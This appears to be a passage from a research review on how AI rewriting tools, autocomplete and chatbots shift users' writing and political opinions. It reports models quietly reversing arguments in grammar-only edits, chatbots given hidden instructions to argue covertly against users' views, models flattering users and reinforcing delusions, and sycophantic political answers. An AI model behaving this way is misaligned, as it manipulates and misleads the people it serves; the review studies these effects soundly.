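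Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked five of the models for a statement of belief on each topic and compared those opinions with the shifts. The correlation was 0.41, so the stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in the shifts. Atheism was the clearest exception, because the models' stated opinions of it were favourable but their edits tended to push other people's posts against it. This may not apply equally to every model, since most of GPT-5.6 Luna's few reversals on atheism were in favour of atheism. A company that checked only its model's answers to a questionnaire could miss how the model shifts opinions when it edits.

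The scoring programs are the weakest part of the study. They sorted 86.6% of the posts correctly overall but only 81.6% of those about feminism, where Gemma's reversals were most common. They can also confuse style with stance. A post whose writer worried about ending up as a vicar scored 0.231 on atheism, and a rewrite that asked readers to "send prayers" scored 0.061, though neither gives an opinion on atheism. However, the scores did change in a sensible way when the team told Gemma to hold particular political views. As the instructions became more conservative, its shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. The direction of the larger shifts is therefore fairly credible, but people would have to judge the posts before the exact sizes could be treated as changes in opinion.

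### How a small shift could spread through a network

A shift of a few hundredths might seem too small to matter. Tsirtsis and colleagues worked out what it could do if the same tool edited posts throughout a social network. They started from a standard model by the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, in which each person repeatedly combines their original view with the views that others express. The new element is an AI tool between the writer and the reader:

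new view = λ × starting view + (1 − λ) × average of the rewritten posts the person reads.

The letter λ (lambda) is the weight people give to their own starting view, or their stubbornness. Suppose everyone is identical, with λ = 0.3 and a starting view of 0.5 on the same scale from 0 to 1. The tool turns a view x into

f(x) = 0.9x + 0.1(0.7).

It keeps 90% of the writer's view and mixes in 10% of a fixed view of its own, 0.7.

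In the first round, everyone writes from a view of 0.5, and the tool publishes 0.45 + 0.07 = 0.52. One rewrite has moved the published view by 0.02. After reading these posts, each person holds a view of 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.514. In the next round they write from 0.514, the tool publishes about 0.533, and their view rises to about 0.523. The steps keep shrinking until the view stops changing, which happens when

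x = 0.3(0.5) + 0.7(0.9x + 0.07).

Solving this gives 0.37x = 0.199, so x is about 0.538. The population has moved by about 0.038, nearly twice the effect of one rewrite. A general formula gives the same answer, with m as the share of the writer's view that the tool keeps (0.9 here):

final shift = (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × shift from one rewrite = 0.7 ÷ 0.37 × 0.02 ≈ 0.038.

If people were more stubborn, the effect would not be amplified. With λ at 0.5, the multiplier would be 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.91, and the population would move by 0.018, which is less than a single rewrite moves a post.

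The worked example assumes that everyone uses the tool for every post, that all have the same stubbornness and starting view, and that readers take each rewritten post as the author's real opinion. It also assumes that the tool's pull never changes and that no news or opposing campaign intervenes. In the example, writers' views change only through what they read from others, although experiments with autocomplete suggest that AI suggestions can affect the writer's own attitudes.

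The team relaxed some of these assumptions in simulations on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus. The Twitter network had about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower connections. Only some of the simulated users had the tool, and its effect on their posts was based on Gemma's measured edits instead of being assumed linear. When the population started out leaning slightly against abortion, average opinion stayed there without the tool and moved towards support as more users adopted it. The effect was greatest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the tool favoured the smaller side.

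In the most extreme setting, the long-run shift was 8.9 times the average effect of one rewrite, though this ratio can be large simply because one rewrite has a tiny effect. The simulations used real follower connections but made-up values for users' views and stubbornness. They show that amplification is possible under reasonable-looking assumptions, but the researchers did not observe it on a working platform.

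### Grok's explanations of other people's posts

A platform can also influence how people read a post without changing its text. X's "Explain this post" button prompts the chatbot Grok to give three short points of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues copied the feature by sending X's published instructions to Grok 4.1 Fast with web search switched on. They generated five explanations for each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, which gave 1,170 claims. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

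There is no rewritten post to compare with an original here, so the baseline is equal treatment of pro-choice and pro-life posts. Grok supported pro-life posts more often. When a post was pro-choice, 35% of the claims supported its stance and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most of the claims supported its stance and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated answers about the same post, the team estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

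The researchers then removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. In the third, X instructs Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". ("Based" is internet slang for saying what one thinks without caring who disapproves.) Without that sentence, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. No other removal had a comparable effect. The posts stayed the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the sentence caused most of the imbalance, even though it names no party and includes the instruction to "remain objective".

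The audit covers one topic and posts from 2016, and it reached Grok through the developer interface instead of X's button. Its labels measure which side a claim helps, not whether the claim is true. In one example given to GPT-5.4, the team counted a medical review's finding on fetal pain as support for abortion. Even so, Grok's tilt on abortion ran in the opposite direction from Gemma's edits, so the direction of a tool's influence can depend on a single line that the company could quickly rewrite.

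### Essays written and revised with AI

Social media posts are short, and telling a model to "make it more engaging" is close to asking for a stronger opinion. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied longer texts in two ways. They first asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Twenty-eight of the 55 used the model for less than 40% of their text, including 12 who refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

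Essays that took no side were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than in the group without AI. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would become about 51%. The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the group without AI.

The comparison is weaker than "randomised trial" suggests, because participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let the model write, and their essays might have been neutral without it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. The study also had no first drafts to use as a baseline.

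The second study compares AI revisions with the writers' own. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student wrote a draft, got comments from an expert and revised the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions ranging from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

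The students' changes were small and varied, while the models made larger changes that mostly moved the essays towards a kind of essay none of the students had written. The team measured differences in vocabulary on a scale that starts at 0, for two texts that use the same words equally often, and rises towards 1 as they diverge. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476, and many by GPT-5 mini scored above 0.7. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns.

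Some grammar corrections changed the argument. One student concluded that America might not be ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Told to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reversed the reason but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, so the argument no longer made sense. It also dropped the student's "perhaps". In other examples, too, the models made essays more favourable to self-driving cars.

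Expert comments can't be the main cause of the models' heavy editing, because the models moved further from the drafts without them. Still, receiving comments along with an instruction to correct only grammar might have confused an editor about what to change. A bigger gap is that Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of changed conclusions but don't count them. The study is strong evidence that models edit more heavily than people do, but weaker evidence of how often a grammar check reverses an argument.

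### Whether the meaning changed or only the wording

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had three models rewrite personal stories and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.84 to 0.90 between the originals and the rewrites, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen took this as confirmation that rewriting had mostly changed the style and preserved the meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues used the same kind of program, including one from the same family, but described the shift they saw as a change in meaning.

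The two conclusions partly reflect different texts, but such programs can't settle the matter. They respond to vocabulary and formality as well as content, so a letter can move a long way when the tool replaces "cons" with "drawbacks". Reversing an argument, as in the doughnut debate that Cunningham and colleagues invented, may barely move a text because the words stay nearly the same.

Tone is also hard to measure. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words associated with emotions and found that general revisions contained 37% to 54% more positive language and 24% to 38% more negative language. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked smaller and older models to improve arguments, including essays from the same student collection. They used a program that gives each text one overall score for tone, and found that the English texts became more negative and the short German ones more positive.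 A model that adds both kinds of emotional language can raise both word counts and still lower the overall score, so the English results don't necessarily conflict, but they don't support the claim that AI rewriting always makes arguments more positive.

*Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) tested whether four AI models could detect changed claims by comparing passages before and after rewriting. In each altered passage, one detail had changed the claim, such as "often" becoming "always". The models wrongly approved the altered claim more often when it appeared inside a broader rewrite than when it was the only edit. The increase ranged from 23 percentage points for GLM to 60 for DeepSeek. In one case DeepSeek identified the change but called it "minor" and approved it. A checklist reduced the errors sharply, although Gemma still approved 19 of 80 altered passages. A company that asks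 a model whether its rewriting feature preserves meaning may therefore get too favourable an answer unless it tells the model exactly what to check.

### Voice, dialect and the author's identity

AI rewriting can remove the signs of who wrote a text even when it keeps every claim. In a study by van Nuenen, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote 300 stories from sources such as oral histories and Reddit. The study tracked 13 features of style, such as sentence length, commas, contractions and the use of "I". When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each feature in the same direction as one another. Contractions fell by 31% on average, words became longer, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The rewritten stories also had fewer words like "because" and more abstract nouns like "realization", so narrators explained less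 and reflected more.

One writer's rushed account of a break-up began "We'd been friends since year 9" and ended with the writer unable to stop crying. GPT-5.4 changed the opening to "We had been friends since Year 9" and "I'm absolutely broken" to "I am absolutely broken". The facts are the same, but the narrator seems calmer in the rewrite.

To see how much individuality survived, van Nuenen tried to match each rewrite to its original by style alone. A random guess would be right 0.3% of the time. The method succeeded for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. The study didn't include rewrites by human editors, who might also have expanded the contractions, so it doesn't show how much more individuality a model removes than a copy-editor would.

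*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested Sourati's earlier argument that language models pull prose towards one norm. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite texts by people whose age, gender, personality or political party they knew. Programs trained on the original texts predicted every one of these traits less accurately from the rewrites than from the originals. For party, the score fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.490.

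When guessing party, the programs mistook rewritten Republican texts for Democratic ones more often than the reverse. The paper reports a very large effect (1.35 standard deviations), but this compares repeated runs of the programs, not individual texts. The lean was therefore consistent from run to run, but a typical Republican's text didn't necessarily change beyond recognition. Nor does the result prove that the arguments moved left. The programs rely on word patterns, so if Democrats in the sample happened to write more formally, formal rewriting alone would make everyone look more Democratic. The rewritten texts also looked as if older people and more men had written them, which a simple shift towards the Democrats wouldn't explain. The finding is better evidence that rewriting obscures who wrote a text than that it shifts texts towards one party. All three models are now old.

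AI rewriting can also make a writer's native language harder to detect. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained programs to guess researchers' first language from the abstracts of their computing papers. Rewriting by three models lowered the programs' scores by about 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the oldest abstracts, one program recognised 56% of the British ones before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterwards. It also labelled more texts from other groups as American after the rewriting.

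Scores on abstracts not rewritten for the experiment were already lower for 2016 to 2022 than for earlier papers, so language models didn't start this process. Better machine translation is probably part of the reason. The further fall after 2023 was too small to distinguish from chance. Utami and Sasano consider their rewriting results an upper bound, since authors don't run every abstract through a model. They also inferred first languages from names and workplaces, so some labels will be wrong.

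*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) reports that AI rewriting in response to ordinary requests removed 10.26% of the cultural markers in texts from several varieties of English, and that expressions which manage politeness were more vulnerable than vocabulary. Similarly, in an experiment with Indian and American writers, AI suggestions moved the Indian writers towards Western style. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six models assigned a higher probability to "I'm going to stay in my room" than to "Imma stay in my room" as a continuation of "But I ain't doing no dishes". This result shows a tendency, but it doesn't measure how often a tool would correct such a sentence in a user's draft.

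Polishing removes hostility more thoroughly than other social signals. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had four small open models polish messages that people had already rated for toxicity, politeness and other qualities. For example, "Some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". For every 10% of a message that a model rewrote, the toxicity signal that a program could detect fell by 9.7% and the politeness signal by 7.8%, while the signals for irony, empathy and topic fell by less than 1%. Translating the messages into German and back changed about a fifth of the words but barely weakened the signals, so rewording alone doesn't explain the loss.

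Many people would be glad to have AI remove the insults from their writing, but removing them has a political effect if one side in a dispute writes more angrily than the other. A council that received only polished letters about an asylum centre might think that the centre's opponents had mild reservations, even if every letter had been polished by the same rule.

### Asking the tool to keep the writer's voice

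The obvious remedy is to tell the model what to leave alone. van Nuenen tested this by asking for an improved story "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone". The table shows the average size of the change in the 13 features, in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally large:

| Model | Ordinary request to improve | Request to preserve voice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 38% |
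| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 33% |

The instruction to preserve the voice cut the average effect by about a third, but 85% of the changes still went in the same direction. It reduced what the models added more than what they removed. Changes in emotional words and word length shrank by about 55%, while the loss of "I" and of small grammatical words shrank by only 10% to 15%. The choice of model mattered more than the instruction, since GPT-5.4 changed the stories less under an ordinary request than either of the other two models did with the instruction.

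*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* found that explicit instructions similarly helped preserve cultural markers, reducing losses by 29%, which would bring the 10.26% down to about 7.3%. Protecting a writer's political stance seems harder. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's position, but it didn't reliably stop AI versions from looking more extreme. Tsirtsis and colleagues also gave the models a standing instruction to keep the user's meaning, and the shifts still happened.

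### Users who can reject the edits

In most of these experiments, nobody could reject a bad edit, but real users can. Someone who opposes the asylum centre would presumably not send a letter that supports it. This objection to the experiments is persuasive for complete reversals, but less so for small shifts.

Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political proposals, then gave them a version from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI paragraph to their own. Other people, who didn't know which paragraphs were which, rated the writers as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale in the AI versions. The changes were smaller, but still present, when the model had the writer's whole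 paragraph rather than only bullet points or a rating.

This looks like the opposite of the neutral essays in the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, and the models probably received different information. In the British study they always received the writer's position and argued for it, while the American essay writers could give the model an open question about money and happiness, which it might well answer in a balanced way. The same tool could therefore weaken the views of a user who gives it only a topic and exaggerate those of a user who gives it an opinion.

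An author's draft is also an imperfect baseline, because people don't always manage to write what they think. About half of the writers who preferred the AI paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did, so some edits may bring a text closer to its author's real view. That could excuse an edit that makes a clumsy letter clearer, but it doesn't easily explain a consistent push in one political direction, unless writers on one side are systematically worse at saying what they mean.

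### From these experiments to commercial products

None of these experiments tested a dedicated paraphrasing product such as QuillBot or Grammarly. The researchers sent requests to language models directly or through their own web pages. A commercial product, by contrast, adds hidden instructions, may choose among several models, and often suggests changes one at a time. The closest commercial equivalent to what Tsirtsis and colleagues tested was LinkedIn's feature for improving posts, which LinkedIn discontinued in 2026 after more than two years.

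The results on style probably apply best to everyday use. Models from several companies all made prose more formal and less personal, and people who paste a draft into a chatbot ask for nearly the same thing the researchers did. The size of the effect will vary. In the study by Chen and Chen, the model that changed 10% of the words kept almost all the social signals, while one that changed 36% kept 42% of the toxicity signal. A product that underlines single errors should therefore do less damage than a button that rewrites the whole message.

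Directional shift is much less certain to carry over to commercial products. Eight of the nine models in the best evidence were open models that a commercial service might not use, and the one commercial model reversed far fewer posts. A product's hidden instructions could also reduce the shift, increase it or reverse its direction, as the sentence in X's instructions did with Grok. Buyers can test a product without knowing those instructions. They could take several hundred letters, half for and half against a local proposal, accept every change the product suggests, and ask readers from both sides to score the original and edited versions without knowing which is which.

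## Experiments on people who use the tools

Studies of outputs can show that a tool changed a letter, but not whether the person who used it thinks differently afterwards. Surveys of users can't settle that either. If people who use a chatbot that favours the asylum centre support the centre more than their neighbours do, the chatbot may have persuaded them, or they may have chosen it because they liked its answers. Random assignment rules out the second explanation because chance decides who gets the slanted tool. The groups start out alike on average, so the tool must have caused any later difference that is too large to be luck. Random assignment doesn't protect comparisons based on what participants chose for themselves. In the essay trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the heavy users may already have differed from the others.

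### Suggestions that appear while people type

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an autocomplete assistant, which suggested the next few words as they wrote and favoured one answer. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, those people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Their answers to a later survey also shifted towards the assistant's view.

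Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all, and published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in schools. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had instructions to favour the tests, and could accept each one with the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

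Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the group without help. Reading a list of the arguments beforehand had a weaker effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the AI's view into their own text. The comparison doesn't completely isolate that cause, because the autocomplete group also saw the arguments repeatedly while deciding what to say, whereas the other group read them before writing.

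Roughly 30% of the autocomplete group accepted no suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. Typing the AI's words therefore can't fully explain the shift, although people who reject every suggestion may differ from the control group in other ways.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The opinions of people who saw the suggestions shifted towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not shift.

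Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. Americans who rated chatbot answers for Westwood, Grimmer and Hall were looking for a slant and often noticed one. In the writing experiment, telling participants about the bias, either before they began or just after they finished, did not reduce the shift.

Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, they may infer their opinions from it, or the AI's arguments may come to mind more easily afterwards. None of these requires people to trust the assistant, which might be why a warning didn't help. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations, and they measured attitudes only in the short term.

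### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) tested autocomplete for cultural bias with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, then an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose who got suggestions from GPT-4o. They didn't tell the model to favour any culture, so the experiment tested its default behaviour.

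With suggestions, the average Indian writer took 180 seconds per task instead of 278, a saving of 35%, and the average American writer took 161 seconds instead of 232, a saving of 30%. The difference between the two savings wasn't statistically significant.

The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans benefited more, because they wrote faster per accepted suggestion. This measure is a writer's total speed, rather than the gain in speed, divided by the number of suggestions accepted. If two people both write 0.3 words per second, one who accepts three suggestions scores 0.10 and one who accepts six scores 0.05. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower even if each suggestion had helped them as much. Indians also changed or deleted a suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, against 59.4% for Americans. The paper reports that gap as significant, but its test treats 100 resamples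 of the same essays as new data.

The evidence on style is better. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means the same content and wording. To see which group's writing moved more towards the other's, the researchers compared essays by Indians who had suggestions with essays by Americans who had none, and vice versa. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing about twice as far as they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small.

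A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote without suggestions and 83.5% when they wrote with them. For the email to the boss, which did not involve a food or festival that could reveal the country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Corrected grammar is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

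The essays written with AI suggestions had less specific cultural detail. One Indian participant writing without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while another writing with them mentioned family gatherings and "a time filled with happiness and warmth". An essay about biryani written without AI specified the Malabar style, with nutmeg, raita and lemon pickle, while one written with AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

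The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Three Indian participants with suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, compared with none without them. The share who chose Christmas was similar, at 13.9% with suggestions and 12.5% without. These differences are too small to show that the model changed anyone's choice, so the experiment gives stronger evidence about how people wrote than about what they chose to write about.

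### Slanted chatbots, summaries and pictures

A chatbot can influence people who aren't writing for publication. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it.

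Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share of the money by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The paper's figures show the largest budget changes among people whose chatbot disagreed with them, although its discussion says that people shifted even further when the chatbot shared their politics.

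The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, but their framing differed. The conservative version stressed the safety of citizens, while the liberal one stressed fairness and vulnerable residents.

In the other task, people asked the chatbot about obscure policies. The conservative version moved members of both parties away from policies that liberals usually support. The liberal version had no extra effect on those policies, because the neutral version had already moved people towards them. A plain explanation can shift opinion on a subject people barely know, so a shift doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation is biased.

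Some 54% of the participants with a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and their answers moved about as much as those of the people who missed it. The groups were too small to rule out a modest protective effect from recognising the slant. The paper recommends teaching people about AI, but this is based on a few correlations with how much participants said they knew about it.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, compared default slant with deliberate slant. Their 1,912 American participants read summaries of Seattle's 1919 general strike and of student protests in 1968 that called for university courses to include minorities' history. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote an ordinary version, a liberal one and a conservative one. All were factually accurate. Participants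 then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47, readers of the ordinary AI summaries 3.57, and readers of the deliberately liberal ones 3.67. The default slant of the ordinary summaries therefore had about half the effect of the deliberate liberal slant. Readers of the conservative summaries averaged 3.36, and only the already conservative among them moved by a statistically significant amount.

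The paper describes the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which overstates a difference of a tenth of a point. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analysed separately. The baseline was Wikipedia, so the experiment shows that GPT-4o's framing had a more liberal effect than Wikipedia's, but not whether either was neutral.

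Summaries in search results can have a similar influence. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Spiro (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four public debates, with or without an AI summary at the top. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its stance than those who saw none.

There is less experimental evidence on stereotyped images. One experiment in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* used text rather than images. People chose character traits for men and women after reading ChatGPT's short descriptions of them. Descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotypical, and descriptions that went against the stereotypes reversed the pattern.

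*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* shows how readily people defer to AI about what they see. Participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. This result falls far short of showing that a biased picture of a nurse or an asylum seeker changes how people view real nurses or asylum seekers.

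### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most of these experiments, participants had to engage with an assigned topic and answered questions about it immediately afterwards. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a service with web search and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states. After participants had used the service for at least four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

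For the next eight weeks, 1,422 participants used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

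The researchers counted answers to a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month as votes. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. The 1-point estimate has a plausible range of −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the covert campaign may have had no effect on this question. On a fuller, three-question scale, the campaign did have a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

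Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the service halfway through. The covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

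### What could reconcile the results

Several of the experiments used five-point scales, which allows a rough comparison. The topics and questions differed, so only the large gaps mean much:

| What people received | Shift in points | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted autocomplete while writing an essay | Nearly 0.5 | After the task |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.49 | Immediately |
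| Deliberately liberal history summaries | 0.21 | Immediately |
| Ordinary GPT-4o history summaries | 0.10 | Immediately |
| Eight weeks of brief covert mentions | 0.05 | Up to eight weeks after a mention |

Writing out a view probably makes some difference, since autocomplete had more effect than a list of the same arguments. But writing an essay isn't necessary for a large effect, because the open conversation shifted people's views just as much without one. The two largest effects both occurred when participants spent several minutes on one political question at the researchers' request.

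The two results from Velez and colleagues differ by a factor of about 10. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by only 51 percentage points, which explains roughly a factor of two. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, its effect on the people it reached was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

Delay may explain another factor of two. Among people whose conversations had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the same calculation gives 0.14. This step is less certain, because how people used the chatbot determined who was in that group. The open conversation still had an effect about 2.6 times as strong, perhaps because it was longer and more forceful. It contained a median of 212 words about basic income, compared with 54 in a covert conversation.

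Other results also suggest that effects fade. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised its effects on mental health or gave a balanced account. The praise's effect on opinion was 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after about nine. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations that reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs still had an effect up to 21 days later. Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted a month.

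Their participants also knew that they might meet persuasive material, which may have made them wary. Velez and colleagues cite DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that a model persuades people less when they perceive it as politically biased, and Orchinik and Rand, who found that a brief lesson in AI literacy offers some protection. A warning may work better against a chatbot's argument than against a suggestion that appears while someone is writing a sentence.

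The eight-week experiment is therefore reassuring about chatbots that bring up politics unprompted, but less so about tools that people use for political tasks. Someone using autocomplete to draft a letter about the asylum centre has already chosen the subject and sees the suggestions while deciding what to say.

Most of these experiments used a stronger slant than products show by default. Fisher and colleagues' neutral chatbot declined to take a position on 76% of the statements in the Political Compass test, while their conservative one declined on 6% and their liberal one on none. Williams-Ceci and colleagues likewise told their assistant which side to favour. Of the two experiments that used a model's ordinary output, the one on history summaries found a small change in opinion and the one on Indian writers found a modest change in style.

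Unlike an experimental slant, a default slant can push every user the same way on many topics for years, and no experiment has measured the effect of this. A product can also depart from its default. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Those insertions were easy to notice, whereas most of the people who wrote with slanted autocomplete saw nothing wrong with it.

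## Audits of chatbots in users' own accounts

Most researchers test chatbots through a developer interface, or API, which lets a program send thousands of questions straight to a model. People who open ChatGPT use the model inside a product that adds the company's system prompt and may also add web search results, details remembered from earlier conversations, and account information such as the user's name and location. Any of these can change an answer about politics, so an API test may miss a slant that users see or find one that they don't. The AI browser audit tested finished products, but the "Explain this post" audit had to imitate X's button through the API.

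### The same questions through both routes

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared how GPT-4o and GPT-5 behaved through the API and through ChatGPT's ordinary chat page. Another AI model played a user who believed in conspiracies, showed signs of mania or psychosis, or was developing a pseudo-scientific theory. It held 20-turn conversations in 14 scenarios with each model by both routes. Research assistants graded behaviours such as flattering the user, reinforcing delusions, pushing back and suggesting outside help.

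GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the chat page, where it referred the user to help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction, so researchers can't correct API results by a fixed amount. Through the API in August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. Two months later the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. The study had only 14 conversations per condition and didn't measure political slant.

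Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran nine standard tests on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used new accounts with memory off, so personalisation can't explain much of what they found. Answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than answers in the chatbot interfaces. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in ChatGPT (90.8% to 93.9%).

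One of the nine tests measures whether a model sides with the user regardless of who was right. The model reads someone's account of a personal conflict, then a version that reverses who was in the right. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the writer's side in both versions 28.4 percentage points more often in the chat product than through the API.

Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests narrowed the accuracy gap only from 6.5 points to 6.4 in the five versions tested. Those copies may be out of date. The companies also don't reveal exactly which model answers in the product, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

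### Answers that follow the asker's politics

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree. When the request didn't mention the asker's politics, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. The share fell to 14–43% when the request began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the asker said they were a progressive Democrat.

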